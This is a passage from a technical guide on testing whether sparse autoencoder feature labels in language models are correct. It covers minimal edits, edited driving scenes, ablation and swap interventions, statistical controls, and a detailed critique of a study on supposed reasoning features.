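| Change of register | "thank you" becomes "cheers, mate" | Changes the tone and keeps the concept | The new wording may be ambiguous |

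The tester should first check that the edit changed only the intended part of the meaning. A person who hasn't seen the activations can do this, or a second model can compare the sentences' embeddings. Embeddings can miss negation, because "I want to thank you" and "I refuse to thank you" share most of their words and their topic. The person should also use the label definition that the tester wrote beforehand, because "I refuse to thank you" is a good negative example for "expressions of gratitude" but would match the broader label "gratitude as a topic".

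The edited text should also be about as natural as the original, since a feature may respond to awkward or broken English. Comparing how well the language model predicts each version can reveal the most unnatural edits. As with any matching and non-matching texts, the two versions should have similar lengths.

Changes in tokenization are easy to overlook. "Thank" at the start of a sentence and "thank" in the middle are usually different tokens, and a rare synonym may split into several. If the cue's tokens differ between cells, that difference may account for part of the measured effect. In most language models, the activation on a token depends only on that token and those before it, so an edit placed after the token where the tester measures the activation can't change it, whatever the feature responds to.

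To catch an accidental change in a second property, the tester can make an irrelevant edit of about the same size, such as replacing "bike" with "car". If this changes the activation as much as removing gratitude does, the effect of removing gratitude is no evidence for the label. Using several substitutions for each sentence also helps, because they are unlikely to all share the same accidental property.

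In a few languages, you can change all the spelling in a sentence without changing its meaning. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) uses Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Converting a sentence from one script to the other gives a language model entirely different tokens for the same words. Karne wrote 30 sentences, a paraphrase of each, and 30 unrelated sentences, used a separate model to check that meaning was preserved across scripts, and kept token counts comparable. In five of Google's Gemma 3 models, Karne measured overlap, the number of features active in both sentences of a pair divided by the number active in either.

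The features active for the same sentence in two scripts had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with about 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in one script and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Changing both the script and the wording gave 0.47. In the largest model, the overlap between scripts rose to 0.65. Many features therefore track something more abstract than tokens. But if both versions activate the same number of features, an overlap of 0.58 means that about 27% of the features active in one script are inactive in the other. Karne measured only whole sets of features, on the last token of each sentence, so the result doesn't show whether any single label is correct. A tester could test a single feature by changing the script in the same way, and a label that names a subject would fail if the feature fired only on the Latin version.

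Other studies use paraphrases to separate meaning from wording. Zou, Jiao and Hu, in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, report culture-selective features that stay the same across paraphrases and task formats. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests supposed reasoning features by inserting cue words into unrelated text and by paraphrasing reasoning traces.

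### Minimal edits for 145 linguistic phenomena

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, applied minimal edits on a much larger scale. They chose 99 linguistic phenomena in English and 46 in Chinese, such as the past tense, similes and politeness. For each, they created 50 sentences that contained it and 50 edited versions that did not, and ran them through Llama-3.1-8B with an SAE for each of its 32 layers. They were looking for features that match a given phenomenon, but the same measurements can be used to test a feature that already has a label.

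Their edits must be as small as possible and preserve the meaning, but these aims can conflict. To remove the passive voice, they suggest replacing "is eaten" with "eats". In "The fish is eaten by the cat", that change alone would make the fish do the eating. Preserving the meaning requires "The cat eats the fish", which also reverses the order of the nouns. Changing the past tense to the present always alters the meaning, because it moves the event to a different time.

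Their first index, feature representation confidence, combines two probabilities. Sufficiency is the probability that adding the phenomenon turns the feature on, among pairs where it was off in the edited sentence. Necessity is the probability that removing the phenomenon turns the feature off, among pairs where it was on in the original. Suppose that in 50 pairs, the feature is on only in the original 36 times, on in both versions 4 times, off in both 9 times, and on only in the edited version once. Then

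sufficiency = 36 / (36 + 9) = 0.80

necessity = 36 / (36 + 4) = 0.90

The index is the harmonic mean of the two probabilities, 0.85. An appendix to the paper instead defines both probabilities from overall firing rates, which would lower the index to 0.82 in this example. The two definitions give the same index if no pair changes in the wrong direction.

For the best-matching features, the average index ranged from 0.75 for morphology to 0.82 for syntax in English, and from 0.64 for morphology to 0.86 for syntax in Chinese. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Jing and colleagues used the same sentences to rank the features by the index and to report their scores. They also ignored activations below a fifth of the maximum when they calculated necessity, so a feature could count as off while still responding weakly to a cue.

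One of Jing and colleagues' examples nearly holds the cue constant. A feature for similes had an activation of 3.288 on "like" in "Her eyes sparkled like stars in the night sky" and 0.557 on "like" in "He looks like his father". Unlike the invented gratitude feature, it responds much more strongly when the concept is present. But the labels "similes" and "similes with the word 'like'" both fit these two numbers, and the tester would need a sentence such as "Her eyes were as bright as stars" to choose between them. The index as a whole has the same problem, because their edits delete or replace the words that express the phenomenon. This often removes both the concept and the cue, and a high score then can't show which one the feature responded to.

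They also noticed that many features fired in only one language, so they mixed English and Chinese sentences to avoid selecting those features. Someone testing an existing label would instead have reason to add the language to the label.

Their second index, feature intervention confidence, measures whether changing a feature affects the text that the model writes. They either set the feature to zero or raised it to 10, and GPT-4o judged whether the phenomenon had become less or more prominent. As a control, they did the same to random features in the same layer. The table gives the success rate for the chosen features, followed by the rate for random ones:

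| Phenomenon | Raising the feature | Ablating the feature | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 60% and 32% | 44% and 20% | 46.9 |
| Linking verbs | 52% and 24% | 48% and 40% | 22.9 |
| Causality | 32% and 20% | 40% and 36% | 12.0 |
| Past tense | 12% and 4% | 48% and 44% | 8.3 |
| Simile | 72% and 52% | 48% and 52% | 6.9 |

The index is the harmonic mean of two rescaled effects. For politeness, raising the feature beat the control by 28 of a possible 68 percentage points, or 0.41. In ablation, the control accounted for 20 of the 44 points, which leaves 24/44 = 0.55. The harmonic mean is 0.47, which appears in the table as 46.9.

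Jing and colleagues conclude that all the features have clear causal effects, but only politeness shows a clear effect in both directions. If each rate comes from 50 independent runs, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so the four-point ablation effects for causality and the past tense could easily be due to chance.

For similes, ablating random features worked slightly better than ablating the chosen ones. The index is still positive because the formula replaces a negative effect with half its absolute value. Under this rule, a much worse result would have raised the index. If ablating the simile features had succeeded in 40% of runs and ablating random ones in 60%, the index would have been about 31. A tester should report the two effects separately and keep their signs.

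### Edited street scenes

A tester can change one object in an image, but it is hard to change only one concept when it is spread over a whole text. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) made such image edits for a model that plans a car's path from a front-camera image, four seconds of past motion and the intended route. In ordinary driving data, a car approaching a red light is often already slowing down, so a feature that seems to detect red lights may only detect low speed. They therefore edited the image and kept the motion and route fixed.

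This precaution was necessary because route and past motion each explained about a quarter of the variation in the SAE's features when the three inputs were varied independently. The image explained 14.3% by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the other two.

An object detector first listed what was in each scene. A vision-language model then proposed one edit from a fixed list, and an image editor carried it out. This process produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes, including 193 in which a green light turned red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. In one published example, turning the light red strongly activated a small set of features and changed the planned path from driving on to stopping.

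Some image edits failed checks that text edits also need. In one, the editor added an oddly placed stop sign, warped the scene and deleted parked cars, so any change in activation could have come from the missing cars. In another, the editor put a pedestrian on a sidewalk away from the car's path. Gagvani and colleagues also count as a failure an edit that added a clearly visible stop sign but barely changed the planned path. That edit may have been valid, in which case the weak response is evidence about the model. An edit's validity should be judged from the image alone, because discarding edits that had little effect makes the remaining ones look more effective.

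The three kinds of edit that should make the car stop also help separate the concept of a reason to stop from the color red. Red lights and stop signs are both red, while pedestrians usually aren't. A feature that responds to reasons for stopping should fire on all three, while one that responds to red objects should fire mainly on the lights and signs. Adding a red awning would test the remaining case, where the color is present but there is no reason to stop.

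Gagvani and colleagues then compared the edits with steering. For the features that responded most to each edit, they measured how much the edit changed the activation and how much amplifying the feature changed the car's braking. The two changes had the same sign in 61% of cases, and their correlation was 0.172. The relation is weaker than their description of it as positive but moderate suggests, because a correlation of this size means that the response to the edit accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the effect on braking.

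The 61% agreement is also less impressive because chance agreement can exceed 50%. If 70% of the features responded positively to the edits and 70% increased braking, the signs would agree 58% of the time even if the two were unrelated. A feature that fires when a light turns red may do little for braking, or even reduce it, so someone who wants to make the car stop can't choose features by their responses to red lights alone.

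The correlation may be weak partly because of the measurements. Faulty edits add noise to one side of the comparison, which pulls the correlation toward zero. If half the variation in each measurement were noise, the true correlation would be about 0.34, which would still leave almost nine-tenths of the variation in braking unexplained. Gagvani and colleagues also amplified each feature in the scenes where it was naturally most active. Amplifying a red-light feature may have little effect when the car is already stopping. A closer comparison would use the same green-light scenes for both tests and raise each feature by as much as turning the light red had raised it.

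## A worked case of falsification on supposed reasoning features

The invented gratitude feature responded far more to the word "thank" than to gratitude. George Ma, Zhongyuan Liang, Irene Chen and Somayeh Sojoudi suspected a similar problem in features that other researchers had linked to reasoning. They tested this in their 2026 ICML paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* A later version of the preprint is titled *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*.

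Researchers usually look for reasoning features by comparing chain-of-thought text, in which a language model works through a problem step by step, with ordinary text. But chain-of-thought text is full of words like "wait", "so" and "let's", so a feature that detects only those words will fire much more on it. Ma, Liang and colleagues inserted such words into ordinary text, then searched for other counterexamples for the features that did not respond. They found no genuine reasoning feature. They show convincingly that many of the features respond to wording, but it is less clear whether a genuine reasoning feature could have passed their tests, because they did not try them on one.

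### Three criteria and 100 candidates

The paper defines a genuine reasoning feature by three criteria. The feature must fire reliably on reasoning in varied domains and much less on other text (reasoning specificity). It must not fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" (non-spurious correlation). Its activation must also stay about the same when the reasoning is reworded without changing its logic (semantic invariance). Reasoning here includes logical deduction, counterfactual reasoning and deliberative planning.

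To find candidates, they ran 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 passages from the Pile, a large public corpus, through each model, and took each feature's highest activation in each text. They ranked the features by Cohen's d, which compares the difference between two averages with how much individual texts vary:

d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

Ma, Liang and colleagues selected the 100 features with the highest d as candidates, provided that each had a d of at least 0.3 and passed two other statistical checks. They repeated this for each configuration, meaning each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. The 14 main configurations cover three layers in each of two Gemma 3 models and one layer in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, with two datasets for each layer. One dataset contains worked solutions to hard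 math problems, and the other contains step-by-step answers to general questions. The candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across configurations, so they did distinguish reasoning text from other text.

The selection method deliberately follows earlier work, including its weaknesses. The reasoning texts differ from the Pile in subject, author and format as well as in reasoning, and a feature can score highly by responding to any of these differences. The features selected also depend heavily on the dataset. In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features for math and the top 100 for general questions shared only 11 to 32 features. A feature for reasoning in general should respond to both datasets, so the small overlap is a reason to doubt many candidates, although a feature can respond to both without ranking in both lists.

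The texts were also short, at 64 tokens or roughly 50 words. Ma, Liang and colleagues truncated each reasoning trace to this length, according to an appendix. That would leave only the opening, where models often restate the problem and announce a plan. This favors features that detect phrases like "First, I need to" over features that track a long chain of inference, which would have little to respond to.

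### Inserting the trigger tokens

For each candidate feature, the researchers listed the single tokens, pairs and triples that activated it most strongly in the reasoning texts. They then inserted some of these into 500 ordinary passages and compared the feature's activation there with that on 500 passages without the insertions. If the feature detects reasoning, inserting a few tokens should change its activation little.

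The experiment used eight methods of inserting the tokens. Some put three tokens, about 5% of a 64-token passage, at the start of the passage, scattered them through it, or replaced random words with them. Others inserted pairs or triples, or added tokens along with the words that usually precede them. Each feature's class depends on the method that produced the largest d between passages with and without insertions.

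| Class | Cohen's d | Chance that a passage with insertions has the higher activation | Average share of candidates | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 71% or more | 44% | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64–71% | 12% | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56–64% | 18% | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2 | Below 56% | 26% | 10–55% |

The shares are for the 14 main configurations. The middle column compares a random passage with insertions to a random passage without them. It is only a rough guide because the calculation assumes activations are normally distributed.

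Ma, Liang and colleagues report in their abstract that 45% to 90% of candidates responded to injection across 22 configurations, but that range covers only the 14 main ones. In the other eight, which use three more models and two other ways of ranking features, the share ran from 43% to 96%. The share of candidates in the strongest class varies more widely and is only 1% to 8% in the two Gemma 2 models, where most features that responded did so weakly.

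The counts are reproducible to within two features per class. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) reports that a new run of the selection and injection steps put 46, 12, 21 and 21 features in the four classes, compared with the published counts of 46, 12, 19 and 23 for the DeepSeek model on math problems.

### How much the injection counts show

A feature counts as responding even if it is only weakly token-driven. At a d of 0.2, a passage with insertions has a higher activation than one without them 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the insertions did nothing. That effect is too small to say that trigger words explain the feature. The significance tests don't make the classes stricter, because with 500 passages in each group, a d of 0.2 already has a p-value of about 0.002.

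Using the largest of eight effects raises the counts further. Suppose a feature's true d is 0.15 with every method, so it should be classed as context-dependent. With 500 passages per group, the measured d has a standard error of about 0.06, so one method would give a value above 0.2 about 21% of the time. If the eight methods were independent, at least one would do so 86% of the time. The real figure is lower because the methods share their comparison passages, but borderline features will still tend to move up a class. This can't explain the strongest class, because a feature with no response would reach even 0.2 in fewer than 1% of cases.

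Cohen's d also doesn't show whether the inserted words activate the feature as strongly as real reasoning does. Ma, Liang and colleagues give raw activations for one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B with math problems:

| | Ordinary text | With insertions | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 416.5 | 549.8 | 558.3 |
| Median activation | 26.2 | 68.5 | 144.2 |

They conclude from the means that injection brings activations to the same level as reasoning text. Injection closes 94% of the gap in mean activation but only 36% of the gap in median activation, probably because a few features with very large activations dominate the means. Fewer features responded to injection in this configuration than in any of the other 13 main configurations, so the gap may be smaller in those.

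A control that inserts random tokens would also help. In the same configuration, inserting the feature's tokens at the start of the passage was the most effective method for about 70% of features. This shifts every other word and gives the inserted tokens almost no context. If three random tokens at the start had also raised activations, some of the effect would not depend on the words most associated with the feature. Ma, Liang and colleagues don't report such a control.

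In the four-cell design of concept and cue, injection compares text that has only the cue with text that has neither, so even a large response doesn't show what the feature does when there is reasoning without the cue. The study used paraphrases to test this, but only on features that had not responded to injection. A feature that got half its activation from trigger words and half from reasoning would therefore count as token-driven, and its response to reasoning would go undetected.

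Injection is also a valid test only when the trigger tokens aren't themselves examples of the concept. Inserting "pizza" and "risotto" would strongly activate a food feature, but its label would still be right. The test makes sense for reasoning because adding "therefore" to a news report doesn't turn it into an argument.

### Searching for counterexamples

The context-dependent features might have responded to reasoning, or to wording that the insertions did not reproduce. To test this, Ma, Liang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro try to refute the claim that each feature detects reasoning. Gemini received the feature's top tokens and several strongly activating reasoning texts, with the activation on every token. It proposed a rival label, a hypothesis about what wording the feature detects. It then wrote five near misses that contained this wording but no reasoning, and five paraphrases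 of activating texts that kept the reasoning but changed the wording.

The activation thresholds for a counterexample depend on the feature's highest activation on any of the reasoning texts:

τ = 0.5 × highest activation

A text without reasoning counts as a false positive if its activation exceeds τ, which is half the highest activation. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if its activation stays below 0.1τ, or 5% of the highest activation. These thresholds are demanding, since many ordinary reasoning texts would also fall short of τ.

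The search stopped once it had three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then used the evidence to classify the feature as a genuine reasoning feature or a confound, which detects something that merely accompanies reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues ran the search on up to 20 features per configuration, 248 in all. Gemini classified none as genuine and 236 as confounds with high confidence. It also rejected all 126 features from the other eight configurations.

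In an earlier version of the study, any reasoning text that avoided the suspected wording could count as a false negative. Paraphrases are a better test because the feature has already activated on the same reasoning in its original wording. If it fails to activate on a paraphrase, that failure is much harder to attribute to a change of subject.

Feature 4010, from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, is one of the clearest examples:

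| Text | What it contains | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A solution that begins by considering how many marbles Olivia has, then adds the two she finds | Reasoning, with "I need to" | Strong, on the word "I" |
| "First, I need to unlock the front door." | The wording, with no real reasoning | Strong |
| "First, I need to wipe the table." | The wording, with no real reasoning | Strong |
| "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally." | The marble problem, reworded and solved | Almost none |

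In Gemini's analysis, the activation was about 677 on both complex planning and everyday chores. The paraphrase keeps the same arithmetic (7 + 2 = 9) but omits the phrase. Together, these texts are good evidence against labeling the feature "reasoning".

They are weaker evidence for Gemini's replacement label, which is that the feature detects the phrase "First, I need to" and fires on "I". The activation on "I" can depend only on that word and the text before it, so "need to" can't affect it. If the feature fires on "I" in this phrase, it must fire equally strongly on "I" in "First, I saw a dog". Gemini gave feature 13167 almost the same description. Like any revised label, Gemini's would need a test on new texts.

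Feature 4010 also shows that injection can miss features that depend on wording. "First, I" is probably only three tokens long, yet the test classified the feature as context-dependent. The triple-injection method inserts only one triple per passage, at a random position, so it may not have reproduced the start of a sentence.

### Counterexamples that may not be counterexamples

Other texts in the appendix are less convincing. One false positive for feature 14872 describes someone working out which board belongs at the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes. In another, someone checks the recommended pressure and tries to find out which car tire is low. Gemini classified both as text without reasoning, but they seem to fit the study's definition of reasoning, which includes deliberative planning. If so, the feature fired correctly on both.

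Some paraphrases lose the reasoning they should preserve. In an activating text for feature 491, the writer decides to look at where ethical problems can arise in AI development, starting with the training data. Its paraphrase states only that the risks are greatest during data collection. This keeps the subject but omits the writer's deliberation about what to consider, so a feature for deliberation should not activate on it.

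Gemini proposed the hypotheses, wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdicts, so a mistaken idea of what counts as reasoning could affect all three steps. Ma, Liang and colleagues report no human check of the texts, so it is unclear how many of the 248 verdicts such a check would change.

### Whether a good feature could have passed

Even with valid texts, a long enough search may reject any imperfect feature. Suppose a feature wrongly fires on 10% of the texts without reasoning and fails to fire on 10% of the paraphrases. Over ten rounds, Gemini can write 50 texts of each kind. If the errors are independent, the probability of finding at least three errors of each kind is about 79%, so the feature would usually fail even though most people would call it a good reasoning feature.

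The searches ended much sooner than this example suggests. Ma, Liang and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features but don't explain why the total isn't 248. Three-quarters of these features needed at most two rounds, and three features reached the limit of ten. The example feature, with its 10% error rates, would have only about a 0.5% chance of producing enough counterexamples in two rounds. If the texts were valid, most of the tested features must therefore have failed on a large share of the texts written for them. Gemini designed these texts to cause errors, so the features could make fewer errors on ordinary text.

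The study's largest omission is that Ma, Liang and colleagues report no positive control, a feature already known to track its concept that goes through the same procedure. Suppose that five of the 248 features were genuine. If the procedure passes 80% of genuine features, it would reject all five only 0.03% of the time, so a result of zero would be strong evidence against there being five. If it passes only 10%, it would reject all five 59% of the time. Without a control, we don't know which pass rate is closer to the real one.

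One possible control is a probe trained on reasoning and non-reasoning texts that contain trigger words equally often. The tester would give Gemini the probe's output as if it were a feature's activation, without revealing its source. Another control is a feature for a different abstract concept that people have already tested with paraphrases. If these controls also failed within two rounds, the search would be too harsh to show anything specific about reasoning features.

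*Beyond Token Scale* offers another candidate, SAEs trained on the average activation over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens instead of on single tokens. When reasoning cues were removed, the best of these detected 66% of cases of backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another. Two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. This is the kind of sensitivity to meaning that the 248 features seem to lack, but a detector that misses a third of cases might still fail a search that needs to find only three paraphrases that don't activate it. A tester who wants to know whether a feature is useful should report error rates on a fixed set of texts as well as the outcome of the search.

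Ma, Liang and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features that researchers select by comparing reasoning text with other text. They do not rule out that some features respond to both a cue and the reasoning, or that a model spreads reasoning over many features or represents it nonlinearly. They recommend treating a difference in activation as a hypothesis to test further.

### Why sparsity might favor cues

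The paper also offers a mathematical reason why SAEs might pick up trigger words instead of reasoning. A cue like "wait" looks much the same each time, so the model can represent it with one direction. Reasoning about algebra looks different from reasoning about a broken car, so the representation of reasoning may vary along many directions. An SAE must describe each activation vector with few features, and the most efficient way to reduce its error is to keep the direction that is large and stable.

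In their simplified model, an activation vector on reasoning text is

h = a·v + b·g

where v is the cue's direction and a is its fixed strength. The vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. It is random, spreads evenly over many directions at right angles to v and to each other, and has an average squared length of 1. Training with a sparsity penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the size of every coefficient and sets those smaller than that amount to zero.

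Suppose a and b are both 1 and the penalty subtracts 0.3. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.7, so 49% of its squared length remains. If the reasoning varies along four directions, its coefficients are typically around 0.5, and about 35% of its squared length remains. If it varies along 100 directions, its coefficients are typically around 0.1. Almost all of them become zero, and only about 0.04% of the squared length remains, even though the reasoning is as large as the cue overall. Ma, Liang and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features instead of using a penalty.

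The conclusion assumes that only the cue has a stable direction. If the model also had a direction for "working through a problem", active to a similar degree in algebra and car repair, the SAE would keep that direction for the same reason it keeps the cue. The argument can't settle whether language models have such a direction, because it assumes they don't.

The simplified model also assumes that the SAE starts with a perfect dictionary of directions, all at right angles to each other. Real SAEs learn overlapping directions, and might learn separate features for common types of reasoning such as backtracking or case analysis. Ma, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully describe how SAEs train or how computations unfold over layers and tokens.

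The chunk-level results fit part of the argument. Averaging over 100 tokens reduces a cue that appears on one token to a hundredth of its strength, while anything that all 100 tokens share stays the same size. In the simplified model, this makes *a* much smaller and leaves any stable component of the reasoning intact. *Beyond Token Scale* gave its chunk-level and token-level SAEs the same average number of active features per input, so sparsity alone can't explain why token-level features failed to detect backtracking without cues, and whether each input is a token or a chunk also matters.

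### Steering and the case for reasoning features

Ma, Liang and colleagues also amplified three top candidates in Gemma 3 12B, each at twice its highest activation on reasoning text, and measured the model's accuracy on two benchmarks, AIME (competition math problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions).

| Feature amplified | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
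| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract in the ICML listing describes these results as "minimal changes", which is true only of feature 578. Amplifying feature 1053 cut GPQA accuracy by almost two-thirds. The AIME results are harder to interpret because the test has only 30 problems, so the drop from 26.7% to 20.0% is a difference of two problems. The body of the paper describes the results more accurately as minimal changes or degradations.

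The large drops don't show that these features are important for reasoning. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model scored below that in both cases, so it may often have failed to give a usable answer. Adding any large vector to a model's activations can disrupt its writing, and the study has no control with random directions of the same size. The study also tested only one high strength, so we can't tell whether a weaker one would have helped.

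Other researchers have reported improvements from steering. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found that amplifying their reasoning features raised benchmark performance by 2.2% and made reasoning traces 20.5% longer. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a gain of seven percentage points from using features to redirect models that had taken a wrong approach.

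These gains are compatible with features that detect or promote cues. A feature that makes a model write "wait" can lead it to check its work, even if the feature carries no information about the reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding "wait" where a model would have stopped thinking substantially improved its accuracy on AIME-style problems. The method in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* starts by choosing features that make keywords for a reasoning strategy more likely. The label "promotes words that begin a new attempt" could be accurate and useful for such a feature.

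Galichin and colleagues also found their features only in models with reasoning abilities. This is some evidence that the features are connected to reasoning, but training a model on reasoning traces also teaches it to write their characteristic phrases, so features for those phrases could appear at the same time.

*How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, by Chen, Plaat and van Stein, reports a different kind of evidence. They copied a small set of features from a run in which a model reasoned step by step into one in which it answered directly, and this made the answer more likely. Ma's group had no comparable test of how the model uses a feature. None of these researchers appears to have replied directly to the criticism.

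Some researchers still infer reasoning labels from activations. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes one feature as a proxy for "exploratory reasoning" and "self-correction" after examining which tokens activate the top 20 features most strongly. That feature accounted for 82% of the strongest activations on easy problems and all of them on hard ones. But a feature that responds only to "wait" could produce the same pattern if models write "wait" more often on hard problems.

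## Removing a feature or swapping its value

To learn what a model does with a feature, a tester changes the feature's activation while the model runs and compares the output with that of an unmodified run on the same text. The tokens that activate the feature don't show this. If a feature labeled "Arabic script" helps the model write Arabic, removing it should make Arabic tokens less likely and leave most other predictions unchanged. But the test can wrongly reject or confirm a label, often because the change to the model is larger or smaller than the tester intended.

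### Three new values for a feature

Let z_j be the activation of feature j on a token, and d_j its decoder direction. An intervention replaces z_j with a new value, z'_j:

| Intervention | New value | Prediction if the label names what the feature does | What a success supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The outputs that the label names become less likely | The model relies on the feature for those outputs |
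| Mean ablation | The feature's average over a set of texts | The output becomes more typical of those texts | The model relies on how far the feature is from its average |
| Swap | The feature's value on a second text | The output moves toward the output for the second text | The feature carries a difference between the two texts |

The result of mean ablation depends on which texts the average covers. Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, with an average activation of 5 on those tokens. Its average over all tokens is 0.005, so mean ablation is nearly the same as zero ablation. Guo and colleagues instead use the feature's average on prompts for the same task, which can be much higher. This tests whether differences in the feature's activation between those prompts matter, but leaves in place whatever the feature contributes to all of them.

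Swapping is the interchange intervention that Huang and colleagues used on neurons, but it works differently on SAE features because most of them are inactive on any given text. Suppose a "Paris" feature has activation 6 on a prompt about Paris and 0 on a prompt about Tokyo. Copying the Tokyo value into the Paris prompt sets the feature to zero, so the swap is the same as zero ablation and removes Paris without adding Tokyo. To make the model answer as if the prompt were about Tokyo, the tester must also give a "Tokyo" feature the value it has on the Tokyo prompt. A fair swap for a concept with several possible values therefore usually involves a group of features.

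### Keeping the reconstruction error

With e for the reconstruction error and b for the decoder's constant, the model's activation vector is

h = b + (sum of z_i d_i over all features) + e

Replacing z_j with z'_j and leaving everything else alone gives

h' = h + (z'_j − z_j) d_j

The edited vector h' still contains the error e, because the edit adds only the change in one feature to the original vector h. If z'_j equals z_j, the edit is zero and the model runs exactly as before. The alternative is to change z_j, run the decoder, and replace h with the decoder's output. This also removes e, so the model may behave differently even if the tester hasn't changed any feature.

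Suppose h is (5, 2) and later layers add its two coordinates to get an output of 7. The SAE has two active features. Feature 1 has activation 3 and direction (1, 0), and feature 2 has activation 2 and direction (0.6, 0.8). With b at zero, the reconstruction is (4.2, 1.6) and the error is (0.8, 0.4).

| | Activation vector | Output | Change from 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded vector, no feature changed | (4.2, 1.6) | 5.8 | −1.2 |
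| Decoded vector, feature 2 set to zero | (3, 0) | 3.0 | −4.0 |
| Original vector with feature 2's contribution subtracted | (3.8, 0.4) | 4.2 | −2.8 |

The feature's own contribution is 2.8. A tester who substitutes the decoded vector and compares the result with the original run would measure 4.0, 30% of which would come from the reconstruction error.

The error can be substantial even in an SAE with a very good reconstruction score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations. But almost all of that variance lay along one direction, and the SAEs failed to explain 33% of the variance outside it. Replacing the model's activations with the SAEs' output would discard that 33% before any test began.

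Another sound method is to compare two decoded vectors, one with the feature and one without it. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* to measure the effects of single features. Both runs omit the reconstruction error, so it can't account for the difference between them. However, both runs use a slightly damaged model, in which the feature may have a different effect than in the original.

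### Measuring the predicted change and the side effects

A label that describes what activates a feature doesn't specify how the feature affects the model's output. A feature that fires on Arabic text might help the model write more Arabic or translate the text into English. Before intervening, the tester has to choose one of these hypotheses and name the outputs that should change, then measure those outputs along with others that should not.

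Probabilities are a poor measure of side effects because they must sum to 1. If ablation lowers one token's probability from 0.50 to 0.25, the combined probability of the other tokens must rise from 0.50 to 0.75, even if the feature affected only that token. Logits are a better measure. These are the scores that a model computes for each token before converting them to probabilities.

Side effects are easier to find on texts where the feature fires, among outputs that the label doesn't mention. Where the feature doesn't fire, z_j is already zero, so zero ablation changes nothing. Most features rarely fire on random text, so a test on random text will find hardly any side effects. The RAVEL benchmark, which Hoang and colleagues used, checks for side effects on attributes that an intervention should leave unchanged. It swaps part of a model's representation of Paris for the corresponding part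 of Tokyo, and the model should then place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French and its continent as Europe.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, combines the two measurements in one ratio:

specificity = (drop in the labelled output) / (average size of the change in other outputs)

A specificity of 1 means the labelled output fell by about as much as the other outputs moved. In a small artificial model with known concepts, Bal's well-trained SAE had a median specificity of 134. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, the median over seven features was 1.6 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 5.3). Seven features are too few to characterize the SAE, and Bal used a fairly crude method to match them to concepts. Still, the contrast suggests that clean effects in an artificial model are a poor guide to effects in a language model.

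The specificity ratio should be reported with the two changes used to calculate it. If the labelled output drops by 0.001 and the other outputs change by 0.00001, specificity is 100, even though both changes are too small to matter. A specificity of zero can mean that the feature fired and had no effect, or that it never fired, so Bal also reports the share of texts on which each feature was active.

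### Controls for the size and place of the edit

Any large enough change to an activation vector will damage a model's predictions, so a drop in the labelled output isn't enough to support a label. The tester has to show that comparable changes don't cause the same drop. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise choosing controls to suit the claim instead of running every available one.

The easiest check is a null edit, in which the tester sets the feature to the value it already has. The output should stay the same apart from rounding error. If it changes, the code is probably replacing the original vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction.

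Adding a random vector of the same length as the edit tests whether the edit's size alone explains its effect. For feature j, that length is |z'_j − z_j| times the length of d_j. This is a weak control, because two random directions in a space with 2,500 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of only about 1/√2500, or 0.02, so a random edit will mostly miss the directions that later layers depend on.

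A stricter control is to ablate other features that are active on the same tokens at about the same strength. The model uses the directions of these features, and many of them matter for predicting the text. If ablating a gratitude feature lowers the probability of "thanks" no more than ablating these other features does, the test shows only that the model relies on its active features.

The number of controls limits how strong the conclusion can be. If a feature is no different from its 20 controls, it still has a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of having the largest effect. With 99 controls, that chance falls to 1%. A tester who wants to stop as soon as the result looks clear needs the sequential methods described earlier.

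The new values should also occur in real texts. A value taken from another text meets this requirement for a single feature, but an arbitrary large number may not. Values that are natural individually can still form an unnatural combination, for instance when the tester switches on a feature for Arabic script in the middle of an English sentence. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that keeping the reconstruction error doesn't prevent this.

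### Features that go with an answer but don't affect it

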